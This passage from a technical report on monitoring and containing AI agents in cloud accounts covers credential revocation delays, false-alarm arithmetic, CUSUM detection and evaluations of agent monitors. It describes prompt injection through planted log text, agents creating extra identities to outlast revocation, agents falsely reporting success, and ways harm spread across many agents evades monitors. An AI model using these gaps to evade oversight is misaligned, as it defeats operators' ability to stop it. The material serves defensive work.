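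Blocking the network path means changing firewall rules so that the agent's machine can't reach other systems. If the model runs elsewhere, the block also cuts the agent off from it, so the agent can't choose a next step even if its process keeps running. The machine stays on, which preserves evidence in its memory. Some firewalls let existing connections continue after a rule changes, so responders may need to close those separately. A copied credential still works from other machines, because the control plane normally accepts calls from anywhere on the internet.

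### Why a temporary credential can outlast the decision to revoke it

In AWS, an agent usually acts by "assuming" a role and receiving a temporary credential. A role's credentials last one hour by default, and customers can extend this to 12 hours. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a wider range of 15 minutes to 36 hours for temporary credentials in general.

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that these credentials remain valid until they expire and that nobody can revoke them earlier. However, AWS checks the permissions behind a credential on every request, so an administrator can make it useless before it expires by denying it all permissions.

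The "Revoke active sessions" button in AWS attaches a policy to the role that denies every action to anyone who assumed the role before a cut-off time, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future to cover sessions that begin while the policy is still spreading.

Anyone who assumes the role after the cut-off has normal access, including the agent if it is still running and still has permission to assume the role. Responders therefore also need to stop the agent or remove that permission. They need to handle long-term access keys separately, because those keys have no issue time for such a policy to check.

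The button affects everyone who uses the role, and AWS warns that they may lose unsaved work. An administrator can instead deny access to a single session. AWS lets customers label a session with a source identity when it begins. Nobody can change this label afterwards, and it carries over if the agent uses one role to assume another, whereas the session's name can change. If each run of an agent had its own source identity, responders could stop one run without interrupting the others.

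If an agent is using an employee's access, disabling the employee's account does not end sessions that have already started. AWS's *Revoke user access* instructs administrators to keep a policy that denies access in place for at least 12 hours. If they remove it sooner, any session that is still active regains access. An administrator who disables the user before ending the user's session can no longer end it from the same console.

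### Why permission changes take time to spread

Cloud providers check permissions in data centres around the world. A change made in one place takes time to reach the others, and until then a request may reach a server that still has the old permissions. Engineers call this eventual consistency. It helps the provider handle very many requests, but access does not end everywhere at once. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to keep permission changes out of the parts of their software that must always work without delay.

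AWS says a policy change might take a few minutes to take effect. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, changes to its own policies typically take 2 minutes but could take 7 minutes or longer.

A deleted key can take even longer to stop working. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes how the security company Aikido tested one type of Google key, which software can use to reach services such as Gemini, Google's language model. In each of ten trials, the testers deleted a key and sent three to five requests a second until Google stopped accepting them. The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the median about 16 and the longest nearly 23.

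Access also declined unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google's console no longer displayed the deleted key, so the owner had no direct way to tell whether it still worked. Leon reports that Google closed the case as "won't fix" and regards the delay as a known property of the system. He recommends treating a deleted key as live and watching its usage for 30 minutes.

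The delay depends heavily on the type of credential. Aikido found that deleted keys for Google service accounts stopped working in about 5 seconds, and a newer type of Gemini key in about a minute. Leon also cites work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found a delay of about 4 seconds for deleted AWS access keys. Even that was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted key.

### Identities that the agent has created

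An agent with enough permissions may have several identities by the time responders act. It might have created a user with a long-term key, assumed a more powerful role, or obtained a token for another service account. Revoking the original credential does not automatically disable these. AWS's button for revoking a role's sessions, for example, has no effect on another role or on a new user's key. If responders miss one identity with permission to create others, the agent can use it to create more.

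Responders therefore need to use the control-plane logs to list every identity the agent created or used, and then everything those identities created. A source identity makes it easier to follow an agent from role to role, but it is tied to a role session, so requests made with a new user's key would not include it.

Log delay also affects this search. If records arrive 5 minutes late, the log responders read at the moment of revocation is missing the agent's last 5 minutes of activity. It also can't include anything the agent does while the revocation spreads. Responders have to search again once those records arrive, and repeat the whole process if they find another identity.

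### What inline checks save and what they cost

An inline check avoids all of these delays for the action it blocks. A gateway that refuses a request to delete a database stops the deletion even if the agent's credential would have allowed it. A check in the kernel can stop the agent from opening a file or making a connection, but it can't inspect the contents of an encrypted API call. Blocking one action does not contain the agent, which may try something else, so blocking a serious action should also trigger the containment steps.

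However, legitimate work also has to wait for the check. Suppose a task involves 200 tool calls. A rule that takes 5 milliseconds per call adds one second in total, while a language model that takes 3 seconds to judge each call adds 10 minutes. If rules first select 5% of the calls for the model, as in the two-stage design of *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the added time falls to about 31 seconds. These times are illustrative, but they show why an organisation might reserve a slow check for its riskiest actions. A person approving each action would take longer still.

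Inline checks also stop some harmless actions. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the probability that a 200-call task suffers at least one wrong block is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

Even an error rate of 0.1% per call gives a long task about an 18% chance of being wrongly interrupted. An alert from a log doesn't interrupt work by itself, so a false alarm mainly wastes an analyst's time. But if the alert automatically revokes a role, a false alarm also interrupts work, because it cuts off everyone who uses that role.

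### From the API call to effective revocation

Suppose an agent in AWS makes an out-of-scope change under a role. The table compares a person reviewing an alert from CloudTrail's log files with an EventBridge alert triggering automatic revocation. Times are measured from the agent's call.

| Step | Log files and a person | EventBridge and automatic revocation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the call | 0 | 0 | Start of the clock |
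| The record reaches the detector | 5 min | 10 s | AWS's average for log files; *10 s assumed* |
| The detector raises an alert | 6 min | 11 s | *Assumed* |
| Someone or something decides to revoke | 26 min | 11 s | *20 min assumed for a person* |
| AWS attaches the policy that denies access | 27 min | 12 s | *Assumed* |
| The policy has spread | 30 min | 3 min 12 s | AWS's "a few minutes", *taken as 3* |

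By the earlier formula, an agent taking 10 actions a minute would complete about 300 in the first case and 32 in the second. An inline check that recognised the change as out of scope would have prevented it.

When a person is in charge, the review causes most of the delay. Replacing AWS's 5-minute average with the two and a half minutes Cox measured would shorten the total by less than a tenth, while cutting the review from 20 minutes to 5 would halve it. With automatic revocation, the policy takes 3 minutes to spread out of a total of 3 minutes and 12 seconds, so a faster detector would hardly help. The 3 minutes may be an overestimate, since AWS allows only about 30 seconds for spreading when it sets the cut-off for its revocation button, which would make the total about 42 seconds. Either way, an automatic response would do better to stop the process and block the network at the same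 time as it revokes the credential, instead of waiting for the policy to spread.

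## What detection theory says about false alarms and speed

Even if a detector received every record instantly, it would still raise false alarms and take time to tell harmful behaviour from normal work. Long before AI agents existed, statisticians found that when harmful cases are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor seldom makes a mistake. They also worked out how many events a monitor must observe, on average, to detect harmful behaviour without raising too many false alarms. The rates in the worked examples are illustrative unless a named source measured them.

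### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the point about rare cases to computer security. His example is a site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, where the computers write a million audit records a day. There are two intrusions a day, and each affects about ten records. If the monitor judges records in groups of ten, 2 of the 100,000 groups are harmful. Axelsson calculated that if a monitor caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless groups, a third of its alarms would still be false.

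The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose an organisation's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, where a session is one agent's work on one task, and 10 of those sessions are harmful. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9.5 harmful sessions on average, along with about 1,000 harmless ones:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.95\times 10}{0.95\times 10+0.01\times 99{,}990}=\frac{9.5}{9.5+999.9}\approx 0.9\%$$

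If each alarm took an analyst ten minutes, the organisation would need 21 analysts working eight-hour days to find nine or ten harmful sessions.

Better recall hardly improves precision. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful sessions would still have a precision of only 1%, because the other 99,990 sessions produce so many false alarms. A precision of 50% means about one false alarm for each true one, which requires a false-positive rate near 0.01%, a hundred times lower than before.

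Even if half the alarms are real, the people who answer them may stop trusting the system. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he cites research on operators in power stations, mills and ships. He interprets it as showing that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. An analyst who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one that follows.

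Precision also depends on how common harmful sessions are. If an attacker hijacked many agents at once and 1% of sessions became harmful, the same monitor's precision would rise to about 49%. Precision falls when a monitor moves from a test with many harmful cases to a workplace with few. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that report success on tasks they have failed. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of these false successes with 50% precision, which implies that about 7% of the runs were false successes. If only 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 0.13%.

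A false-positive rate also depends on what the monitor counts as one case, which Axelsson calls the unit of analysis problem. Suppose a monitor judges each of a session's 200 actions separately, and one flagged action is enough to flag the session. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.01% per session, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 2 million harmless actions. To interpret a vendor's claim of a 0.1% false-positive rate, a customer therefore needs to know whether the rate is per action, per session or per day.

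### Screening in two stages

The two-stage design described earlier, in which a fast filter selects sessions for a slower judge such as a language model, can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the filter is the monitor from the example, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% on the selected sessions.

| Per day | Filter alone | Filter and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 9.5 | 8.55 |
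| Harmless sessions flagged | 1,000 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 30% |
| Recall | 95% | 85.5% |

Analysts now receive about 29 alarms a day instead of 1,009, but missed harmful sessions rise from 0.5 to 1.45 a day because the judge wrongly clears some that the filter had caught. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gives a figure of about 4 seconds per judgement for a language model. At that speed, the judge needs about 67 minutes of running time a day to read the flagged sessions, instead of the 111 hours it would need to read every session.

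These results depend on the judge's error rate for the sessions that the filter flags, which are not typical. They may contain rare commands or repeated permission errors, and the judge may flag them for the same reasons as the filter. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary sessions could wrongly flag a much larger share of these. If it repeated 10% of the filter's false alarms, precision would fall from 30% to about 8%, and if it repeated half of them, to 1.7%. A judge that flagged every session the filter flagged would keep recall at 95% but leave precision at 0.9%.

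Research on automated grading suggests that classifiers and language models often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared fast classifiers with language models at grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts against fixed criteria. When one of the classifiers was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Passing the classifier's uncertain verdicts to a language model cut costs, but improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight.

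Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

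Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation $\rho$, then $n$ judges provide as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However large $n$ becomes, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about judges whose errors remain positively correlated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families amounted to only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

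None of these studies tested security monitors, and detectors that use different evidence may share fewer errors. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a language-model judge with a statistical monitor that reads agents' telemetry. The judge detected all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted to a different goal, but only 18% of cases in which corrupted information had entered an agent's context. The monitor detected all the corruption cases.

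Such differences don't automatically make a good two-stage system. If the judge reviews only the sessions the monitor flags, and can overrule it, the judge would clear most of the corruption cases. To benefit from both, an organisation would have to raise an alarm when either one flags a session, which adds their false alarms together. Two-stage screening works best when both stages catch the same harmful sessions but make different mistakes about harmless ones.

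### Accumulating evidence over time

A monitor can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. It analyses "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. The statistical theory of sequential detection deals with the same choice, and covers how soon a monitor can detect a change in a stream of events, given a limit on false alarms.

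The theory began in factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts compared each new measurement with fixed limits and ignored earlier ones (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). This works for large, sudden faults, but after a small change it may take a very long time for any one measurement to cross a limit. E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a method now called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

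CUSUM needs two descriptions of behaviour. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of event $x$ during normal work and $f_1(x)$ its probability during harmful behaviour. After each event, the monitor updates its total $W$:

$$W_{n+1}=\max\left(0,\;W_n+\ln\frac{f_1(x_{n+1})}{f_0(x_{n+1})}\right),\qquad W_0=0$$

It raises an alarm when $W$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose 10% of an agent's calls normally fail with a permission error, and the share rises to 20% after someone hijacks the agent. An error is twice as likely after the hijacking, so each one adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the total. A successful call is slightly less likely, so it subtracts about 0.12. During normal work the total tends to fall by 0.037 per call and keeps returning to zero, which is its minimum. After the hijacking it rises by 0.044 per call on average. A single error doesn't prove that the agent was hijacked, but a sustained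 excess of errors eventually takes the total over the threshold.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how much longer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a retrospective on his work, explains that no detector has the shortest delay for every possible moment at which a change might occur. Lorden therefore compared detectors by their worst-case average delay. He considered the least convenient starting moment and the least convenient events before it. For a detector that averages at least $\gamma$ events between false alarms, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

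$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}\ \text{events}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that each event adds once harmful behaviour has begun. It is 0.044 in the example of permission errors. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula intuitively by noting that a detector has to collect $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence before it stops, and each event supplies $D$ units on average. The approximation becomes accurate as $\gamma$ grows. CUSUM with a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ achieves this delay, and George Moustakides later proved that no method does better by Lorden's criterion.

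With $\gamma=1{,}000{,}000$ and $D=0.05$, the delay is $13.8/0.05$, or about 276 events. Other values give the following delays:

| Mean events between false alarms | $D=0.05$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=3.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 184 | 18 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 276 | 28 | 4 |
| 100,000,000 | 368 | 37 | 5 |

Reducing false alarms a hundredfold adds only 92 events to the delay at $D=0.05$, because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$. The information per event affects the delay much more. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* gives the largest value in the table, an estimate of about 3.5 units per token for a detector that looks for the point where a model's output becomes false. A security monitor that reads only whether calls succeeded would get far less information per event.

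Rare cases are still a problem for sequential detection. If the 100,000 daily sessions contain 200 actions each, the monitor reads 20 million actions a day, and at one false alarm per million actions it raises about 20 false alarms a day. A delay of 276 actions is a bigger problem because it is longer than a session. If the monitor resets its total at the start of each session, a harmful session would usually end before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

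Real agents also tend to fail soon after something goes wrong. Dubey applied his monitors to a public collection of agent runs. Of the 771 runs that failed, 61% ended within three steps of the first sign of trouble. In his own tests, when the agent took at least nine steps after the trouble began, a monitor that accumulated evidence detected 40 percentage points more failures than one that judged each step alone. When the agent took three steps or fewer, the difference was 9 points. Dubey studied faulty agents rather than attacks, but the limitation would apply to both because it comes from the number of steps.

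### How many actions an agent completes before containment

The earlier estimate of actions before containment treated detection delay as a fixed number of minutes. That suits a rule that one event can trigger, but a monitor that accumulates evidence has to wait for a certain number of actions. Separating the two kinds of delay gives

$$N\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}+r\,T$$

where $D$ now stands for information per event, $r$ is the number of actions per minute, and $T$ is the log delay plus the response delay in minutes.

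Suppose $T$ is 35 minutes, which would cover a late log file and a person's review. In that time, an agent acting once a second completes 2,100 more actions, and one acting once a minute completes 35. Adding the 276 actions that the monitor needs as evidence gives totals of 2,376 and 311. The fast agent is active for about 40 minutes and the slow one for more than five hours, because the slow agent takes over four and a half hours to produce 276 actions.

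Different improvements therefore help against different agents:

| | One action a second | One action a minute |
|---|---|---|
| $D=0.05$, $T=35$ minutes | 2,376 | 311 |
| Ten times more information per event ($D=0.5$) | 2,128 | 63 |
| Fixed delay reduced to 5 minutes | 576 | 281 |

Better statistics reduce the slow agent's total by four-fifths but the fast agent's by a tenth. Faster logs and responses reduce the fast agent's total more than the slow agent's. The two kinds of delay contribute equally at about 8 actions a minute, so an organisation needs to know how fast its agents work before deciding which delay to shorten.

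One action a second is slightly faster than the speed Modgil (2026) measured in *Bistable by Construction*. He recorded 65 gaps between the actions of an agent fixing software with a small language model, and the median gap was 1.53 seconds. At that speed, an agent would complete about 1,370 actions in 35 minutes. In a correction to the paper, Modgil adds that agents using the most capable models acted more slowly in a later comparison.

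Modgil's main experiment shows how a monitor can fail when its score depends on clock time. He replayed 20 records of coding agents with different gaps between the same actions. One monitor kept a score that rose after each error and faded by half every 150 seconds. With no gap between actions, the score crossed the alarm threshold in all 20 records and then stayed above it almost continuously. With gaps of 60 seconds or more, it never reached the threshold because it faded faster than new errors raised it. A CUSUM necessarily raised the same alarms at every speed, because its total changes only when an event arrives. Many security tools count events per minute or per hour, so a change in an agent's speed could alter their results even if its behaviour stayed the same.

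### When the assumptions fail

Lorden's result assumes that the monitor has an accurate statistical model of the harmful behaviour. Suppose the hijacked agent in the earlier example has broad permissions, and its error rate rises only from 10% to 14%. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 20% would then tend to fall, because errors would raise it by less than successful calls lowered it. The monitor would eventually raise an alarm by chance, but the formula's estimate of 311 calls (13.8 divided by 0.044) would be far too low.

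Statisticians have partly solved this problem. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe methods that consider a whole family of possible changes, such as every error rate above 11%, and choose the best fit or average over them. For very low false-alarm rates, these methods are about as fast as a detector that knew the true change in advance. They need more memory and computing because the monitor has to store a history of events instead of one running total. They also can't help if the harmful behaviour lies outside the family. For example, an agent that restarts prod-api when asked only for a diagnosis may produce no errors.

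Lorden's result offers some protection against deliberate attackers because it covers the worst case. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, his measure of delay corresponds to an adversary who watches the same events as the monitor and chooses the worst moment to begin. But if the attacker can also choose how to behave, $D$ is no longer a fixed property of the attack, and the defender can't calculate the delay in advance.

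The simple formula also assumes that events are independent, but an agent's actions are not. A failed call often leads to a retry that fails for the same reason. In the example, 20 permission errors in a row add about 13.9 to the total, enough to trigger an alarm. If errors were independent, such a run would have a probability of $0.1^{20}$, but an administrator could cause one by removing a single permission by mistake. False alarms would therefore be far more common than one per million events.

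One solution is to judge each event in light of earlier ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors of language models should look for changes in how each event depends on the past. Under suitable conditions, a version of CUSUM for dependent events has a delay of the same form, with $D$ replaced by the long-run information per event. A retry after a failure would then add little to the CUSUM total, because healthy agents retry too. But the monitor needs a good model of how healthy agents respond to every kind of setback.

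A guarantee against false alarms needs weaker assumptions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves one for a related test without assuming independence, as long as the probability of a bad outcome stays within a set limit on every task during normal operation. The administrator's mistake would break that condition, because after the first few errors another one is almost certain.

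### Whether agents have a stable baseline

Both CUSUM and simpler forms of anomaly detection need a baseline, and some critics argue that agents change too often to have one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists changes in prompts, the model, tools, retrieved information, user feedback and refusal rules. Many containers also exist for only minutes, so a monitor that learns what is normal for each one would have little time to do so.

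Dubey's results support this argument. He trained a monitor on healthy runs of an agent using one language model, then switched the agent to a model from another family, keeping the task and tools the same. After the switch, the monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a failed run as more suspicious than a healthy one, was 0.527, barely better than chance. It also flagged 75% of healthy runs. An organisation with 100,000 sessions a day would get about 75,000 false alarms on the day it switched models.

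Retraining the monitor on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the new agent did have a recognisable normal pattern. Retraining took under two seconds of computing but required at least 15 new healthy runs in Dubey's tests. Someone has to establish that those runs are healthy, and until then the monitor has no valid baseline. Axelsson also warned that if a system retrains automatically on recent activity, an attacker could gradually train it to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

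Defenders of baselines reply that some parts of an agent's work vary much less than its wording or style. An agent that restarts services has no reason to create user accounts, whichever model it uses. Its role and permissions change only when an administrator changes them, which leaves a record. It may also use its tools in a fairly stable order, for example by always reading the monitoring data before proposing a restart. Attaching the baseline to the role instead of the container would let the monitor keep its history when the container disappears.

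Dubey wrote fixed checks that verified whether an agent had made every call its task required and whether its final total matched the results its tools had returned. Without adjustment, the checks caught all 110 failed runs of the agent with the new model and flagged none of its 10 healthy ones. Another check, on whether each tool's result had a valid form, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs but missed several kinds of failure completely.

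These results favour steady features, but they don't establish a false-positive rate low enough for rare attacks. When a check raises no false alarms in $n$ harmless runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true false-positive rate is about $3/n$. For 1,825 runs that limit is 0.16%, sixteen times the 0.01% needed for 50% precision in the example of 100,000 sessions. Showing that a check achieves 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms.

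The reply is strongest for roles and permissions, because they limit what an agent has any reason to do. It is weaker for tool order, because a new model may solve the same problem in a different sequence, and Dubey's checks tested whether the agent had made certain calls, not their order. Misuse within a role also goes largely undetected, such as an unrequested restart by an agent that restarts prod-api every week.

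### Harm in a single action or across many agents

Some harmful acts, such as making a private database public, take a single API call, so a monitor can't accumulate evidence over a sequence of actions. That call alone would trigger a CUSUM with $\gamma=1{,}000{,}000$ only if it were at least a million times more likely during harmful behaviour than during normal work. Creating an administrator account might meet this condition if the agent's role never involves managing accounts, but making a database public might not if the agent sometimes publishes data for good reasons.

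The problem of rare cases then returns, with each action counted as a separate case. Only an inline check could prevent the call, and limiting that check to a short list of serious actions would keep its false alarms down.

Harm can also come from many small actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which every action is authorised but the combination does damage. If an attacker controls 100 agents, and each takes three harmful actions that provide 0.05 units of information apiece, each agent's total rises by only about 0.15, far below the threshold of 13.8. Counted together, the 300 actions provide 15 units, which would be enough to cross it.

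A central monitor could combine the streams. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) studies a similar arrangement where many sensors report to one fusion center. But simply adding every agent's events together would hide the change. If the 100 hijacked agents were among 10,000 and their error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the overall rate would rise only to 10.1%. A CUSUM would need about 2.5 million events to detect that, but the attack involves 300 events.

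The monitor therefore has to group the right agents, perhaps by a shared credential, a common target or a document that they all read. AgentLoupe's labels show one way to find such a connection, as they linked two sessions through a file that both had used. Each grouping the monitor tries creates another stream that can raise false alarms. With 1,000 groupings of similar size, keeping the total number of false alarms unchanged would require a $\gamma$ about 1,000 times larger for each stream. At $D=0.05$, that adds 138 events to the delay, and the 300 actions in the example would no longer be enough.

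There is little evidence on how well real monitors handle attacks that build up across sessions. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security, including 13 on benchmarks and evaluation, and found no benchmark for such attacks.

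## Controlled tests of detectors on agent behaviour

Researchers have tested several detectors built for AI agents, and the better ones flagged between about 73% and 98% of the harmful runs. Many also flagged several per cent of the harmless runs, which would be far too many for an organisation with 100,000 sessions a day. The researchers had usually built the harmful runs themselves, mostly from office, medical or financial tasks rather than work in cloud accounts.

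### Learning the normal order of tools

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns which tools an agent normally calls, in what order and under what conditions. It is designed to work from the records of a gateway between the agent and its tools, which contain each call's input, output and place in the sequence. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company may be unable to obtain for an agent it buys from someone else.

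It learns from harmless traces in three steps:

1. It gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any trace, and lowers the levels until all the traces are consistent. Two tools that appear in either order end up on the same level.
2. It splits each trace into smaller units with one tool from each level. For example, a hospital agent might look up a patient's symptoms, find the right departments, and fetch checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry. This trace becomes two units, one for each department.
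3. A language model turns each unit into a rule and merges similar rules. One merged rule might be that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis then checks whether the units in a new trace match the structure it has learned. If they do, a language model checks whether the conditions match too. A mismatch at either stage raises an alarm.

Liu and colleagues tested this on an agent that a technology company uses to find vulnerabilities in software. The agent collects context, prepares it, analyses the code, verifies the result by examining the running program, and writes a report. Suppose the harmless traces put these stages on levels 1 to 5. In one test, text planted in a configuration file made the agent write its report before the verification, so the levels ran 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. Levels may never fall within a valid trace, so the drop from 5 to 4 triggers an alarm. In another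 test, the trace passes the check on order but fails the check on conditions, because the verification stage received a script that opened an outside connection instead of the usual web address.

The check on order weakens as the agent's normal behaviour becomes more varied. If the report had come before the verification in even one harmless trace, the two stages would share a level and either order would pass. TraceAegis would probably also miss an agent that restarts prod-api after someone asks only for a diagnosis, because the gateway records don't include the user's request and the agent's ordinary work includes restarts after memory queries.

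For the main tests, Liu and colleagues built a hospital agent and a purchasing agent, and collected 1,300 harmless and 300 harmful traces for each. Half of the harmful traces followed an unfamiliar sequence. The other half followed a familiar one with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The paper gives precision and recall but no false-positive rate. Its scores imply that each test used 300 harmless traces alongside the 300 harmful ones, which makes it possible to calculate the rate:

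| Task and language model | Recall, model alone | False-positive rate, model alone | Recall, TraceAegis | False-positive rate, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 7.7% |
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 5.0% | 96.3% | 3.3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 2.3% | 93.3% | 6.0% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 4.0% | 93.3% | 7.0% |

TraceAegis greatly increased recall, but in three of these four cases it also increased false alarms. The results depended heavily on the language model used. With Gemma-3-27B, the smallest model tested, the false-positive rate was 36% for the hospital agent and 22% for the purchasing agent.

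At the technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 traces that the testers had altered. Liu and colleagues call this an accuracy of 94.3%, but all 140 traces were harmful, so the figure is recall and doesn't measure false alarms in the company's ordinary work. They don't report how long the checks take or what they cost.

### Tracing what led to each action

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checks what influenced each of an agent's actions, whether or not the action is unusual. It treats the agent's run like a computer program and draws a program-dependence graph of it. The graph has a node for each prompt, tool, argument, result and piece of data, with an arrow from one node to another if the first influenced the second.

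Before a tool call runs, a language model reads the earlier prompts, results and reasoning, and identifies which of them led the agent to choose that tool and which supplied each argument. A register of tools then adds effects that the trace leaves out, such as the folder that copying a code repository creates on the machine.

AgentArmor labels each node low, medium or high for confidentiality and for integrity, which here means how far to trust the source. A node with one source inherits its labels, and a node with several takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. It blocks the call if confidential data would flow to a less confidential place, or if an untrusted source would control something that requires trust.

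Suppose a user asks an agent to diagnose prod-api, and a planted line in a log tells the agent to delete a database. The deletion depends on the log. If outsiders can write to that log, its integrity is low, so AgentArmor would block the call. If the user had asked for the deletion, it would depend on the user's request, and AgentArmor would allow the call.

This method is hard to apply to cloud operations, where an agent's job is to act on telemetry such as logs and measurements. If an administrator labels all telemetry as untrusted, AgentArmor may also block a legitimate restart that depends on a memory reading, but labelling it as trusted lets an attacker who can write to the logs influence the agent's actions. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) cite an experiment in which planted telemetry led agents to compromise the computer clusters they managed.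 AgentArmor also relies on a language model to label information, and Shah and Kathrotia point out that planted instructions can target the models that security tools use for this.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, and over 7,000 security test cases. In the main comparison, AgentArmor reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 41% to 3%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 73% to 72%. A classifier that scanned each tool result for planted instructions, and stopped the agent when it found any, reduced task completion to 43% because of false alarms.

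Without a defence, 28% of attacks succeeded against agents that used the language model GPT-4o, and 17% against agents that used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. AgentArmor stopped 93% of the attacks on GPT-4o agents that would otherwise have succeeded, with a false-positive rate of 2%. For GPT-4o-mini agents, it stopped 85%, with a false-positive rate of 8% that rose to 19% for one wording of the attack. Every action has to wait while a language model reads the earlier prompts and results, and the amount of reading grows with the length of the run.

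### State machines and goals

A third approach tracks an agent's progress through a required procedure. *MI9* (2025), by Wang, Singhal and colleagues, most of them at the bank Barclays, proposes a system that does this with finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. For a rule that a manager must approve bank transfers, the machine starts in the "idle" state and moves to "pending approval" when an agent calls the transfer tool. If a manager's approval arrives within 60 seconds, the procedure is complete. Otherwise the machine reports a violation.

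The paper claims that late records can make such a machine miss violations but never raise false alarms. This doesn't seem to hold for the approval rule. If the manager approves after 20 seconds but the record takes five minutes to arrive, the machine will report a violation that didn't happen. Missing records have the same effect. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study by Kekatos and colleagues in which a rule-based monitor read existing agent logs and flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps.

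MI9 also has a separate baseline for each goal, so that an agent can behave differently when its task changes without causing an alarm. It compares recent events with the baseline using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are from their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap. If an agent's actions on diagnostic tasks shift from the normal 90% reads and 10% changes to 60% reads and 40% changes, the result is about 0.06.

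A separate baseline for each goal could help detect agents that exceed their task. Restarting prod-api is normal during a repair but not during a diagnosis. However, a single action has little effect on a distribution. If diagnostic sessions normally involve no changes, one restart among 50 calls gives a divergence of only 0.007. A fixed rule against changes during a diagnosis would detect that restart much more reliably, provided the monitor knows the goal.

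MI9 can respond to an alarm at four levels. It can watch the agent more closely and add human checks, let the agent finish its current task but not plan new ones, remove some of the agent's tools, or move the agent to a simulated environment. Only the last level keeps the agent from affecting real systems. The levels are meant to avoid the damage an abrupt stop can do, for instance if a trading agent leaves a deal half finished.

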